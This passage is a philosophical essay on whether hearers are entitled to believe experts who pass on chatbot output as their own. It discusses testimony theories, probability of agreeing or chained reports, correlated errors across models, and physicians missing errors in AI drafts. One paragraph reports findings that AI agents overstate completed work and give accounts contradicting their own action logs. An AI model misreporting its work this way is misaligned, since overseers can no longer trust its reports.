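In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Benson-Tilsen (2025) argues that generated text is not the testimony of the person who posts it. He starts from two people who publish identical texts after thinking in different ways. He argues that the difference matters to readers because they also want to ask the writer follow-up questions, watch her view change as she learns more, and keep track of how often she is right. A person who posts generated text as her own presents readers with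 thinking she has not done.

He also believed, in 2025, that language models lacked the kind of thought that matters here. But his argument doesn't depend on this. He says the practice would be similarly bad if they had minds, because the text would still not be the poster's testimony. If ChatGPT were a brilliant engineer with a mind of its own, someone who posted its analysis as hers would be passing off another engineer's thinking.

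Benson-Tilsen also argues that if generated text contains something surprising, the poster either has not investigated it thoroughly and should not post it, or has investigated it and could write something better herself. The second claim is doubtful, because an engineer who has checked every step may still write badly or be working in her third language, and her readers might reasonably prefer the edited draft.

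One commenter noted that the forum had recently promoted a post that its author had generated with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and then substantially edited. Another compared the post with the author's original draft and found that two of its first-person remarks, including one about his teenage years, appeared in the draft word for word. Those remarks were clearly his testimony, however the rest of the post is classified. A third commenter said that much the same objection applies to human ghostwriters, who had caused less trouble only because they cost so much more.

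Benson-Tilsen can accept much of this, since he grants that his objection gets weaker the more the poster changes the text. But as with Autenrieth's report, how much someone changed the text doesn't reliably show how carefully she thought about it.

Benson-Tilsen shares the ordinary view that people answer for what they sign, even though his title implies that generated text is not the poster's testimony. He says that someone who later dismisses a false claim as mere generated text is falsifying the record by which others judge her reliability. He objects that she has taken responsibility for an assertion without doing the thinking that should lie behind it.

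### Agents that remember and correct themselves

Much of this debate concerned chatbots that answered a question and did nothing more. AI agents can now keep records across sessions, run tests and revise their work. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay pointed out that GPT-5 already wrote code and corrected itself when given a hard enough problem. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had meant investigation that produces new concepts. That is a much narrower claim than his original one, that a language model will not correct itself or run experiments.

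An agent with a memory also comes closer to meeting Butlin and Viebahn's conditions. It could record that a user had caught three of its errors about gas limits, and check such figures more carefully from then on. It would then remain sensitive to its credibility after training. But the self-cleaning thermometer does something similar. Memory alone doesn't give either of them anything to lose, and it doesn't make an agent morally responsible. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that there is still little evidence on how memory, tools and action affect questions about the minds of these systems.

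Self-correction can make a system's output answerable to the facts. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, uses this term for output where a mismatch with the facts can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. A model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and repairs the code meets this condition, but one that writes a plausible citation from the patterns in its training text does not. Answerability to the facts differs from answerability to other people. A program can respond to every failed test without owing anybody an explanation, while a stubborn expert owes an explanation even if no evidence will change his mind.

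The agents' accounts of their own work need checking too. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a paper on agents that promise things they cannot do, cites recent findings that agents overstate what they have completed and write reports that do not match the logs of their actions. An agent might report that it had consulted the safety data sheet when its log showed that it had not. People also make false reports about their work, so these findings do not prove that agents cannot assert. But an engineer should read the log before offering the agent's defence of a figure as her own.

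### Evidence that nobody asserted

Sparrow and Flenady go too far when they say that AI output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it, as their own photocell example shows. A thermometer makes no assertions, but its reading is evidence of the temperature because the reading would probably have been different if the temperature had been. They could reply that a person must first judge the thermometer reliable. People do need a reason to trust it before using it, but its readings tracked the temperature before anyone had checked them.

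The same holds when the output is a sentence. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, whom Freiman discusses, calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but she thinks a traveller who discovers that a machine is speaking keeps his basis for believing the train times. Reynolds describes a laboratory testing a sample for lead. The instrument's reading, the calibration log and the database entry all support the claim that the sample contains 3.2 milligrams, though perhaps only the clinician asserts it. If a language model wrote the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports, the sentence would be very poor evidence, even if it happened to be true.

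So ChatGPT's figure for propylene can be good evidence even though nobody has asserted it. Its strength as evidence depends on how reliably ChatGPT gets such figures right, and the manager can take that into account only if he knows that the figure came from ChatGPT. When the engineer presents it as her own, he will judge it by her record instead.

Some claims lose nearly all their value if a machine made them up. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay contrasted a 2,000-digit number that disproves a mathematical conjecture with a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. Anyone can check the number, so it does not matter whether an AI system produced it, but the accounts are worth having only if veterans gave them. An expert report can contain both kinds of claim. A reader can recalculate a gas concentration, but the statement "I inspected the wiring" is evidence only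 if somebody inspected it.

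## What entitles a hearer to believe an expert who relays AI output

When the engineer says "It's about 2 percent", the plant manager believes her and sets the gas alarm. He has measured nothing himself, and he doesn't know that she copied the figure from ChatGPT without checking it. Even if she had looked the figure up, philosophers would disagree about what makes his belief reasonable. *Reductionists* hold that he needs independent evidence that she is reliable. *Anti-reductionists* hold that he may believe her unless he has a reason for doubt. On the *assurance view*, her giving him her word is itself a reason to believe the figure. A copied figure poses a different problem for each view.

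### Evidence that the speaker is reliable

David Hume, the best-known early reductionist, argues in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* that people believe witnesses only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. They have also learned from experience that reports do so because people have fairly good memories, tend to tell the truth, and feel ashamed when caught in a falsehood. Hume thinks hearers should be more suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, hesitate, or have a personal stake in what they say.

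The engineer would feel ashamed if someone caught her in a falsehood, so she has a reason to check ChatGPT's answer. But if she doesn't check it, her capacity for shame doesn't make the answer more accurate.

The standard objection to Hume comes from the philosopher C. A. J. Coady. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains it, confirming that testimony is generally reliable would require checking more reports about history, medicine and so on than anyone has time to check. Asking other people to confirm them would not help, because their answers are more testimony. If Hume's requirement were correct, people would have hardly any justified beliefs from testimony.

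In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker defends a more modest version. She agrees that nobody could confirm from scratch that testimony in general is reliable, partly because children acquire their language and their picture of the world by simply trusting adults. But she thinks a hearer needs to establish only that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement. The speaker must be sincere, and she must be competent, meaning that if she sincerely made the statement on this occasion, it would be true. The hearer may presume sincerity as long as he stays alert for signs of deceit. He may also presume competence on everyday matters, such as what the speaker had for breakfast. On other subjects, he needs to know something specific about her abilities and circumstances.

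A flammability limit is not an everyday matter, so the manager needs such knowledge, and he seems to have it. The engineer has the right degree, and her figures have been correct for years. Fricker accepts track records as evidence, though she thinks it is better for a hearer to work out why the speaker made the claim. The manager assumes that the engineer said 2 percent because she had learned the figure or looked it up. But she got it from ChatGPT, and none of his evidence is about ChatGPT.

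The engineer may still be trustworthy in Fricker's sense. If ChatGPT is very reliable about flammability limits, any limit she sincerely states after consulting it will almost certainly be correct. The manager would be right to think her trustworthy, but his reasons would have little to do with ChatGPT's reliability, which is what makes her trustworthy.

Watching the engineer more closely would not have helped her hearer. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2009) argues from research on lie detection that hearers who monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness do no better than hearers who trust blindly. Other researchers dispute this, but the dispute hardly matters here, because the engineer believes the figure and even a perfect lie detector would pass her. Fricker herself notes that honest mistakes are harder to spot than lies.

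Critics also object that local reductionism demands too much of ordinary hearers. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without being able to judge their parents' reliability, and a traveller in a new country can surely believe a stranger who says her hotel is three blocks away. These are good objections to a theory of all testimony, but they have much less force when an adult consults an expert whose qualifications and past work he can check.

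### A track record that belongs to someone else

The damage to the manager's evidence is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose that 95 percent of what the engineer says is right when she works on her own, and that the manager knows this from years of comparing her figures with measurements. She then starts taking 40 percent of her statements from ChatGPT without checking them, and ChatGPT is right about 80 percent of these. Her accuracy is now:

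0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.57 + 0.32 = 0.89

Her error rate has risen from 5 percent to 11 percent, but the manager still gives every statement 95 percent confidence. That is correct for the statements she worked out herself but much too high for the others, of which one in five is wrong.

If ChatGPT were right 98 percent of the time instead, her accuracy would be 0.57 + 0.392, or 96.2 percent, which is better than she managed alone.

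| | Statements that are right | Her own errors per 100 statements | ChatGPT's errors per 100 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No ChatGPT** | 95% | 5 | 0 |
| **ChatGPT right 80% of the time** | 89% | 3 | 8 |
| **ChatGPT right 98% of the time** | 96.2% | 3 | 0.8 |

If only accuracy matters, the change in the bottom row is an improvement. But when one of her statements turns out to be false, the manager still cannot tell which source to question, because he sees only that the statement came from her. With the weaker system, nearly three-quarters of the errors are ChatGPT's, and he ought to ask her to stop using it or start checking its output. With the stronger one, about four-fifths are hers, and he ought to look at how she does her own calculations.

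A reductionist could reply that the manager need only keep counting. After a few hundred more statements he would notice that about 89 percent were right and lower his confidence. He wouldn't need to know about ChatGPT, just as he doesn't need to know which handbook she uses. This is a fair reply if she keeps using ChatGPT for the same kinds of question. But she will probably use it for the questions she finds hardest, which are often ones he can't check, so his record would consist mostly of her own answers. OpenAI might also replace the model, which would change how often she is right even though she hadn't changed. And 89 percent, though correct on average, is too low for her own statements and too high for ChatGPT's.

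The example also assumes that she would have been right 95 percent of the time on the questions she gave to ChatGPT. If they were outside her field and she would have got only 70 percent right alone, even the weaker system raised her overall accuracy from 85 percent to 89. Still, an engineer working alone might have said "I don't know" to some of those questions, and the manager could then have asked someone else.

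### Trust by default

Thomas Reid argues in *The Philosophy of Reid* that trust comes before experience. He holds that people have two complementary natural dispositions, one to speak the truth and one to believe what others tell them. He calls the second the "principle of credulity". If people learned to trust from experience, he reasons, children would be the least trusting and would grow more trusting with age. In fact, children believe everything until they meet with deceit. Reid adds that if people believed only what they had examined, most could find no reason to believe even a thousandth of what they hear.

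Coady sides with Reid. Besides objecting to Hume, he offers what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists as the argument "from the Comprehensibility of Testimony". Roughly, if the speakers of a language mostly said false things, nobody could work out what their words meant. Anyone who understands a language therefore already has some reason to think its speakers are mostly right.

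Tyler Burge gives a more elaborate defence, which Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs. Burge's *Acceptance Principle* is that a person is entitled to accept what others present to him as true, if he understands it, unless he has stronger reasons not to. He supports it in two steps:

1. Intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth.

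For Burge, intelligible speech is a sign of truth, though further information can override it. But lying is sometimes rational. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth whatever the speaker's interests, so a liar is using reason against one of its purposes. The hearer may presume that the speaker isn't lying unless there is some special sign of it.

It is disputed whether ChatGPT is a rational source, but the engineer certainly is one, so the first step holds for her. The problem is with the second step. Burge thinks rationality points to truth partly because a rational person would not assert things on matters where she lacks competence, but an engineer who passes on an analysis she does not understand does exactly this. The manager's default trust is meant for a speaker who understands what she is saying, and in this case there may not be one. Reid's principles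 leave a similar gap. The engineer tells the manager what she really thinks, which makes her honest, but whether she is right depends on how she came to think it.

Burge would nevertheless say that the manager is entitled to believe her. On his account, as Graham explains, a way of forming beliefs must be reliable in *normal conditions*, roughly those in which people acquired it. A hearer who unknowingly leaves those conditions keeps his entitlement, just as someone who believes a skilled liar does. This seems right, since the manager has done nothing wrong, but his entitlement does not make the people who work near his gas alarm any safer.

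Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason, because something can have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's mechanism for detecting danger may give false alarms more often than not and still keep enough rabbits alive. If Graham is right, default trust may depend on contingent facts about human society, presumably including the fact that speakers usually have some grasp of what they are telling people. If most experts came to pass on answers they had not examined, experts would no longer usually have that grasp, and default trust in them would need some other support.

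Opponents of anti-reductionism mainly worry about gullibility. Fricker calls the supposed right to trust without evidence "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". In Jennifer Lackey's example, you see aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, and you read in it that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. You have no particular reason to doubt this, but it would be odd to believe it.

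An anti-reductionist might answer that the notebook's strange origin is itself a reason for doubt. That may be right, and the same answer would cover a page of text from an unfamiliar AI system. But the manager has no such reason for doubt, because he hears ChatGPT's figure from a colleague he has known for years and nothing about it seems strange.

### The speaker's word as the reason

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think both sides overlook the assurance a speaker gives. When she tells a hearer something, she invites him to trust her and assures him that it is true. On their view, this assurance gives him a reason to believe her that is not evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one argument for this. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that someone was there whether or not she meant to leave it, whereas an assurance supports a claim only because the speaker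 intended it to.

In Lackey's objection, your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging what people say. Your friend assured only you, yet Evelyn's belief seems as well justified as yours. If the shop turns out to be shut, you may have a right to complain and Evelyn may not, but that right doesn't make it any more likely that the shop is open.

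The engineer's case supports Lackey's view. The engineer addressed the manager, meant him to rely on her, and assured him that the limit was 2 percent. Her act of telling was complete, but she had nothing to back it up.

Suppose a shop guarantees a kettle it has never tested. The guarantee is worth having, since the customer will get her money back if the kettle fails, but it gives her little reason to believe that the kettle works. It would give her more reason if shops that guaranteed bad kettles soon went out of business, since a shop would then be foolish not to test them. But the guarantee would then be evidence about the kettle, which is what a reductionist says a hearer needs. The engineer's guarantee works in the same way. If she checks her figures because she could lose her job over a mistake, her word is evidence about propylene. If she copied the figure, the manager knows whom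 to blame but has no more reason to believe it, even though she has made herself answerable.

Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, use Paul Faulkner's theory of trust to add to Sanford Goldberg's contrast between relying on an agent and relying on an instrument. On Faulkner's theory, a patient predicts that his doctor will be honest and also expects his dependence on her to move her to be honest with him. Similarly, the manager expected his dependence on the engineer to move her to take care, but she took a figure from a system that could not have known he existed.

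A defender of the assurance view can say that only good assurances give a hearer reason to believe, and that this one was defective. That is plausible, but the manager cannot tell whether the assurance is defective without asking how she got the figure.

### Learning from someone who does not know

Suppose now that ChatGPT's figure is correct and that ChatGPT almost never gets such figures wrong. Many philosophers have thought that the manager still could not come to know the limit from an engineer who does not know it herself. They compare testimony with memory. They argue that a speaker cannot pass on knowledge she does not have, just as you cannot know something today by remembering it if you never knew it before.

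Lackey's best-known counterexample is a creationist teacher called Stella. She does not believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she has read the textbooks and teaches her fourth-grade class that it did. Her pupils believe her, and they now seem to know something that Stella does not.

Unlike Stella, the engineer believes what she says and lacks good grounds for it. Another of Lackey's cases is closer to hers. An optician gives Persia eye drops and tells her that her sight will be unreliable for three hours. He is wrong this time, but she has no reason to think so. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park, and later tells her friend Fred about it. Persia should not have trusted her eyes, but Fred, who doesn't know about the drops, seems to learn from her that there was a badger.

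Both speakers have a reliable source, a textbook for Stella and good eyesight for Persia. This fits Lackey's own theory, which holds that the speaker must in fact be a reliable reporter and that the hearer needs only enough reason to make relying on her not irrational. On that theory, the manager could well learn the limit from an engineer whose source is right 98 percent of the time, even though he trusts her because of her training. If her source is right only 80 percent of the time, he surely does not know the limit, even when the figure happens to be correct.

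Stella also understands what she is relaying, which the engineer may not. If the textbook misprinted the name *Homo erectus*, she would notice, and she could answer a pupil who asked what the fossils looked like. An engineer who copies a figure may not notice that the answer was about propane.

Ólafsson (2025) argues in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission* that knowledge from testimony also requires a "basic epistemic achievement" somewhere earlier in the chain, meaning a success that falls short of knowledge but for which someone deserves credit. The pupils' knowledge can draw on the work of the biologists behind the textbook, and the manager's can presumably draw on that of the chemist who measured the limit. If an opinion originates with ChatGPT, the credit would have to go to ChatGPT itself. Ólafsson thinks a sufficiently general AI system that can reflect on its own competence might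 one day earn it.

This condition may be too strict. Suppose an AI system finds a new mathematical proof, a separate program checks every step, and the engineer tells the manager the theorem. It would be strange to say that the manager can't know the theorem just because no person has worked through the proof. Ólafsson could reasonably reply that the people who wrote the checking program deserve some credit.

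### When honest speakers come under suspicion

The manager now reads in the news that engineers have been passing on ChatGPT's answers as their own. The news may be a *defeater* for his belief about propylene, meaning information that removes or weakens his justification for it. Fricker distinguishes strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from a circumstance that merely raises the question. The news only raises the question, because it doesn't show that this engineer copied anything. The manager may go on believing her if only strong evidence can defeat default trust, but he has to find out more if a serious question is enough. Asking a second engineer may not settle the question even if they agree, since the second might have used the same chatbot.

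How much confidence he should lose depends on how many engineers relay AI answers without saying so and how good those answers are. Suppose half of them work without AI and are right 95 percent of the time, while the other half relay answers from the weaker ChatGPT of the earlier example and are right 89 percent of the time. A manager who cannot tell them apart should have 92 percent confidence in each. Those who work without AI then lose three points through no fault of their own, and those who relay its answers gain three. With the stronger ChatGPT, the average would be 95.6 percent, so the engineers who work without AI would gain slightly.

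People's suspicions are unlikely to follow this arithmetic. In *The AI-mediated communication dilemma*, which is about social media, Sahebi and Formosa (2025) argue that AI's involvement in messages does seem to lower people's trust in them, and that this loss is justified only in some cases. Since readers can rarely tell which case they are in, they will sometimes be gullible if they trust as much as before, and will do an injustice to speakers who deserve to be believed if they trust less across the board.

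"Injustice" seems too strong a word if the manager only lowers his confidence by three points. He is responding sensibly to the evidence he has, and the honest engineer's complaint is against the colleagues whose silence made her look like them. The word fits better if he dismisses her report because its prose is suspiciously smooth, or if he questions only the engineers he was already inclined to doubt.

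She can protect herself to some extent by saying where the figure came from. Someone who had copied it from ChatGPT could also say "I looked it up in the supplier's data sheet", but he would be lying, and plenty of people who would keep quiet about ChatGPT would not tell an outright lie about it. The manager can also ask to see the sheet. This helps much less when an engineer who has inspected gas detectors for thirty years thinks that one looks wrong. She may be right without being able to say exactly why, and she has no data sheet to show him.

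## What repetition by several experts adds

A plant manager who doubts his engineer's answer can ask two more engineers. If all three agree, he will feel much surer, but how sure he should be depends on whether each worked out the answer independently or it passed from one to the next. Writers on probability have studied both cases since the seventeenth century.

### A claim passed along a chain

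The English clergyman George Hooper, in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* (1699), priced a report as if it were money. Suppose a man tells you that you have come into £1,200, and you trust him to five-sixths of certainty. His word is worth £1,000 to you. If he had the news from someone else whom you trust equally, it is worth five-sixths of £1,000, or about £833. In general, a chain of *n* reporters who each have credibility *p* has credibility *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. Three reporters at 0.9 give:

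0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

Hooper noticed that a report loses credibility as it passes from one reporter to the next, like compound interest in reverse. If each reporter reduces its credibility by the same proportion as a year's discounting at 6 percent, the report has an even chance of being true after about twelve reporters.

The formula assumes that every link makes a claim less reliable, which fits gossip better than pasted text. Hooper rated written copies as much more reliable than spoken reports, and estimated that a written tradition might take 7,000 years to lose half its certainty. If ten people paste the same paragraph from ChatGPT, the tenth copy is about as reliable as the first and contains the same mistakes. A link can also improve a claim, as when an engineer looks up ChatGPT's figure and corrects it before passing it on. The formula can't represent this because it only multiplies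 by numbers below one.

The figure of 0.729 is the chance that nobody in the chain made a mistake. This is not quite the chance that the claim is true, because a claim can still be true by luck when someone has made a mistake. In 1987 the American law professor Richard Friedman proposed a method, *route analysis*, that takes this into account. It traces the routes by which the report could have come about, first if the claim is true and then if it is false. The report supports the claim to the extent that the first set of routes is more likely than the second.

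Suppose the manager wants to know whether air containing 1.5 percent propylene will burn. ChatGPT answers, the engineer passes the answer to a colleague, and the colleague tells the manager. Each of the three makes a mistake one time in ten, and each mistake turns a yes into a no or a no into a yes. The manager hears the correct answer if nobody makes a mistake (72.9 percent) or if two mistakes cancel out (2.7 percent), for a total of 75.6 percent. If the answer were a figure such as "2 percent", the chance would be close to 72.9 percent, because a second mistake would rarely restore the original number.

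Route analysis makes a bigger difference when someone wanted a particular answer. Autenrieth asked ChatGPT for a report that would show 3M to be 0 percent at fault. If 3M really bore none of the fault, that request would produce a draft saying so. If 3M bore half of it, the same request would very probably have produced the same draft. The draft's conclusion was therefore almost no evidence either way, however often ChatGPT is right when someone asks it a neutral question. (US courts treat chains of human statements as layered hearsay and examine each link.)

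### Three engineers who agree

Hooper also had a rule for witnesses who agree. If each is five-sixths credible, the first leaves you one-sixth short of certainty, and the second makes up five-sixths of that gap, leaving one thirty-sixth. For *n* witnesses, each with credibility *p*, the rule gives 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so three at 0.9 give 0.999, or odds of 999 to 1.

The modern answer is slightly lower. Suppose the manager puts 1,000 yes-or-no questions to three engineers who work independently and are each right 90 percent of the time. All three will be right about 729 times and all wrong about once, and they will disagree on the other 270. When they agree, the manager can rule out those 270, so the odds are 729 to 1 that they are right. Hooper's 999 counts the disagreements as successes. His rule is reasonable if *p* means the chance that a witness is completely trustworthy, because one such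 witness among the three is enough. If *p* means how often a witness is right, the rule fails, since it would give 75 percent credibility to two engineers who tossed coins and happened to agree.

The same figure comes from multiplying odds. If the manager starts with even odds, each engineer's agreement multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or 9, so three agreements bring them to 729 to 1 (9 × 9 × 9). If he had started at 99 to 1 against the claim, the same three reports would have brought him only to about 7 to 1 in favour.

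Suppose instead that all three engineers copy ChatGPT's answer to each question, and that ChatGPT is also right 90 percent of the time. They will always agree, and on 100 of the 1,000 questions they will all be wrong. The odds that their answer is right are 9 to 1, the same as if he had asked only one of them.

Engineers who start from ChatGPT's answer and check it fall between these cases. Suppose each of the three independently catches half of ChatGPT's errors and never rejects a correct answer. All three accept the 900 correct answers, and they all miss an eighth of the 100 wrong ones. An answer that all three accept is therefore right with probability 0.9/0.9125, or about 98.6%.

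| How the three reached their answer | Agree and right, per 1,000 questions | Agree and wrong, per 1,000 questions | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worked independently** | 729 | 1 | 99.9% |
| **Copied one ChatGPT answer** | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| **Copied it, each catching half the errors** | 900 | 12.5 | 98.6% |

Each checker doubles the odds that the answer is right, from 9 to 1 up to 72 to 1 for all three. It would take seven checkers to do better than three engineers who worked independently. These figures also assume that the checkers catch different errors. If all three only ask whether the answer looks plausible, they may all miss the same 50 errors, and an answer that all three approve is then 94.7 percent likely to be right, the same as with one checker.

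How to weigh a split vote depends on whether the experts reached their answers independently. If two independent engineers say that the mixture won't burn and a third says that it will, the manager should side with the two, because the odds are 9 to 1 that they are right. If all three started from ChatGPT's answer and the third rejected it after checking, he should side with her. On the assumptions above, checkers never reject a correct answer, so she is certainly right. Real checkers sometimes do, but her objection would still deserve far more weight than one vote in three.

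Checking makes the agreed answer more likely to be true. Attribution doesn't change that likelihood, but it lets the manager see which row of the table applies. If he takes three copied answers for independent ones, he expects an agreed answer to be wrong once in 730 times, when it is actually wrong once in ten. If he thinks there is even a 20 percent chance that all three copied the same answer, their agreement gives him odds of only about 37 to 1 that the answer is right, instead of 729 to 1. Engineers who did work separately could restore the higher odds by showing him how they reached their answers.

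### Whether followers count

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice should side with the majority when experts disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but even a thousand followers agreeing with him would add no evidence beyond his own opinion.

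Goldman proves this with the odds. Once a novice has heard the first expert, a second one's agreement multiplies his odds by this ratio:

(chance that she agrees with the first expert if the claim is true) ÷ (chance that she agrees with him if it is false)

A blind follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The ratio is also 1 for a follower who copies the guru only 40 percent of the time, if she is no more likely to copy him when he is right. Goldman calls such followers *non-discriminating reflectors*. For the checking engineers the ratio was 1/0.5, so each of them doubled the odds.

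Goldman describes two ways a second expert can add something. She can reach the claim independently of the first expert, for example through a separate experiment. Or she can start from his reasons, consider objections he missed, and find that they fail. Someone who relays an AI system's claim ought to do the second. Goldman also denies that a novice may simply presume that experts are independent, because people in the same field have often learned from the same third person. That makes 729 to 1 optimistic even for engineers who have never used a chatbot. But a chatbot can also be a common source for experts in different fields, such as an engineer and a toxicologist, where the manager is unlikely to look for one.

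David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, recount his example of a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know her record believe her forecast, you have more reason to believe it too, because they may be good judges of forecasters even though none of them can forecast the weather. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive about climate science, where most scientists can judge which colleagues to trust on questions they have not studied.

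Coady is right if the manager doesn't know how reliable the source is. Suppose he thinks ChatGPT is equally likely to be right 95 percent of the time or 60 percent of the time. His confidence in its answers is then 77.5 percent. If he learns that his engineers tested it and would have stopped using it if it were right only 60 percent of the time, he can raise his confidence to 95 percent. But the increase comes from their testing, so he would have gained as much if they had never mentioned propylene. Many people also use a chatbot because their employer pays for it or their colleagues use it, which is no sign of good judgement.

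Coady defends rumours on similar grounds. He argues that people are less likely to repeat what they find implausible, so a widespread rumour has been screened by many people. Alexandra objects that a group with shared false beliefs will find false rumours plausible. Alexandra grants that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to improve as they spread, but attributes this to conditions such as hearers having a stake in the truth and some colleagues knowing the facts. The objection applies strongly to text from language models, which is usually plausible whether or not it is true.

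Jennifer Lackey goes further than Coady, arguing that nobody has defined a kind of dependence that makes a rational person's agreement worthless. In her view, someone who relies on a source rationally has at least considered whether to trust it, and someone who merely parrots it is no longer the other experts' equal. In *Belief Dependence* (2019), Barnett responds by imagining millions of people who tell the sex of chickens by their strut, a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. They are all rational, and none has copied from another. But if they all say that a chicken is male, you should be 90 percent confident, just as if only one of them had said it.

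Barnett concludes that a second opinion adds nothing if you knew in advance that it would match the first, whether or not one expert copied the other. So the opinions of three engineers who live in different cities and have never met may count as only one if each engineer put the same question to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT will not always give three experts the same answer, since its output varies with the wording and partly at random, but randomness alone doesn't make the extra answers informative. Barnett imagines a student who copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, yet it adds no evidence for anyone who has seen the neighbour's. Agreement between several ChatGPT answers would be some evidence that they are correct if ChatGPT varied more on the questions it gets wrong, though it would not reveal an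 error ChatGPT makes every time.

*Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* (Lahno, 2014) shows that a majority of equally competent experts who judge independently can still fail to settle a question if they all rely on the same evidence. Lahno's examples of evidence include the PSA blood test, which can be high because of prostate cancer or a benign swelling. If three doctors read the same result, their agreement makes it very likely that the level is high, but does not help rule out the swelling as the cause.

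### Different systems, same mistakes

Recent measurements suggest that having one engineer use ChatGPT, another Claude and the third Gemini would help less than the manager might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time, but the vote could not identify which. Weak models probably also lowered the vote's accuracy, and a tempting wrong option would attract human candidates too.

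Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The gap is large, but the human figure comes from earlier research, and some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong at once.

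Improving the models may not stop them from sharing errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are individually more accurate or come from the same developer. Agreement between more accurate models can still be better evidence overall, because they make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are harder to catch by asking another model.

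Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims, using 15 models whose trained parameters anyone can download. They use a standard formula for the chance that both models accept a false claim. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, it is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

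If two systems are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both would accept a false claim 1 percent of the time. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the models' written verdicts, and a correlation of that size would raise the rate to 3.25 percent. If errors on true claims behave the same way, agreement between two such systems gives the manager odds of about 26 to 1 that a claim is true, compared with 81 to 1 if the errors were independent.

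Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether it helps to pair models from different families, such as those of rival developers. When they read each model's verdict from its internal activity, mixed pairs had a lower error correlation than same-family pairs, 0.26 against 0.36. But mixed pairs still accepted 8.9 percent of the false claims together, against 9.8 percent for same-family pairs, and with another way of reading the activity they did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest came from how often each model was wrong. For a manager who wants a second system to check the first, its accuracy therefore matters more than who made it. Large panels have the same problem. The paper cites a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine leading models acting as judges provide about as much independent information as two votes.

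Some shared errors can be found without knowing the right answer. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that 61 is larger than 72, both have accepted a false claim. Checking for contradictions misses any mistake that the models make consistently. If two models both confuse propylene with propane, each can give an engineer the same wrong boiling point, reject every other figure she suggests, and never contradict itself.

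## Why people pass on AI output unchecked and unacknowledged

Failing to check AI output and failing to disclose its use are separate faults with largely different causes. If three engineers each catch half of ChatGPT's errors, an answer they all agree on is much safer to rely on, but people who review AI text may catch fewer than half. Experiments show that people who admit to using AI can lose their audience's trust, which gives them a reason not to disclose it.

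### Doctors who missed errors in AI drafts

*Automation bias* is over-reliance on a machine's suggestions. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* explains that a physician with this bias does not question what an AI system gives her. Accepting a reliable system's answer may be sensible, so reliance alone is not a bias. It becomes one when she accepts an answer that she would have recognised as wrong if she had stopped to think.

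In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending." Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one that dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

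In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed four AI-generated drafts that contained errors. On average, they missed the errors in two-thirds of these drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35 and 45 percent (seven to nine physicians) sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four must have edited each draft but left the error in. A patient who saw those edits might wrongly conclude that the doctor had checked the advice.

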